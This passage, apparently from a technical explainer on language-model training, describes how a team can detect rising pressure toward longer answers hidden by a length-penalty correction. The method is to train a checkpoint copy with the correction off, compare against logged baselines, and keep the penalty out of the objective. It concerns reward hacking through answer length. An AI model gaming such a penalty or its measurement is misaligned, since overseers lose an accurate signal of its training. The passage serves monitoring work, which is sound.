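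A correction of fixed size gives no such signal, so the team can instead copy a checkpoint, switch off the correction and train the copy for about 20 steps. If the copy's answers grow much faster than they did in the same test earlier in the run, the pressure towards longer answers has increased. Both tests have to use the same prompts and learning rate, since a change in either could also affect how fast the answers grow.

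A team needs a baseline for the size of the correction, logged from earlier runs that turned out well. Harder problems call for longer working, so a length penalty may have to rise in a sound run too, and without the baseline the team can't recognise an abnormal rise. The correction must also stay out of the objective, because if engineers choose settings to keep $\lambda$ small, it becomes another controlled number.
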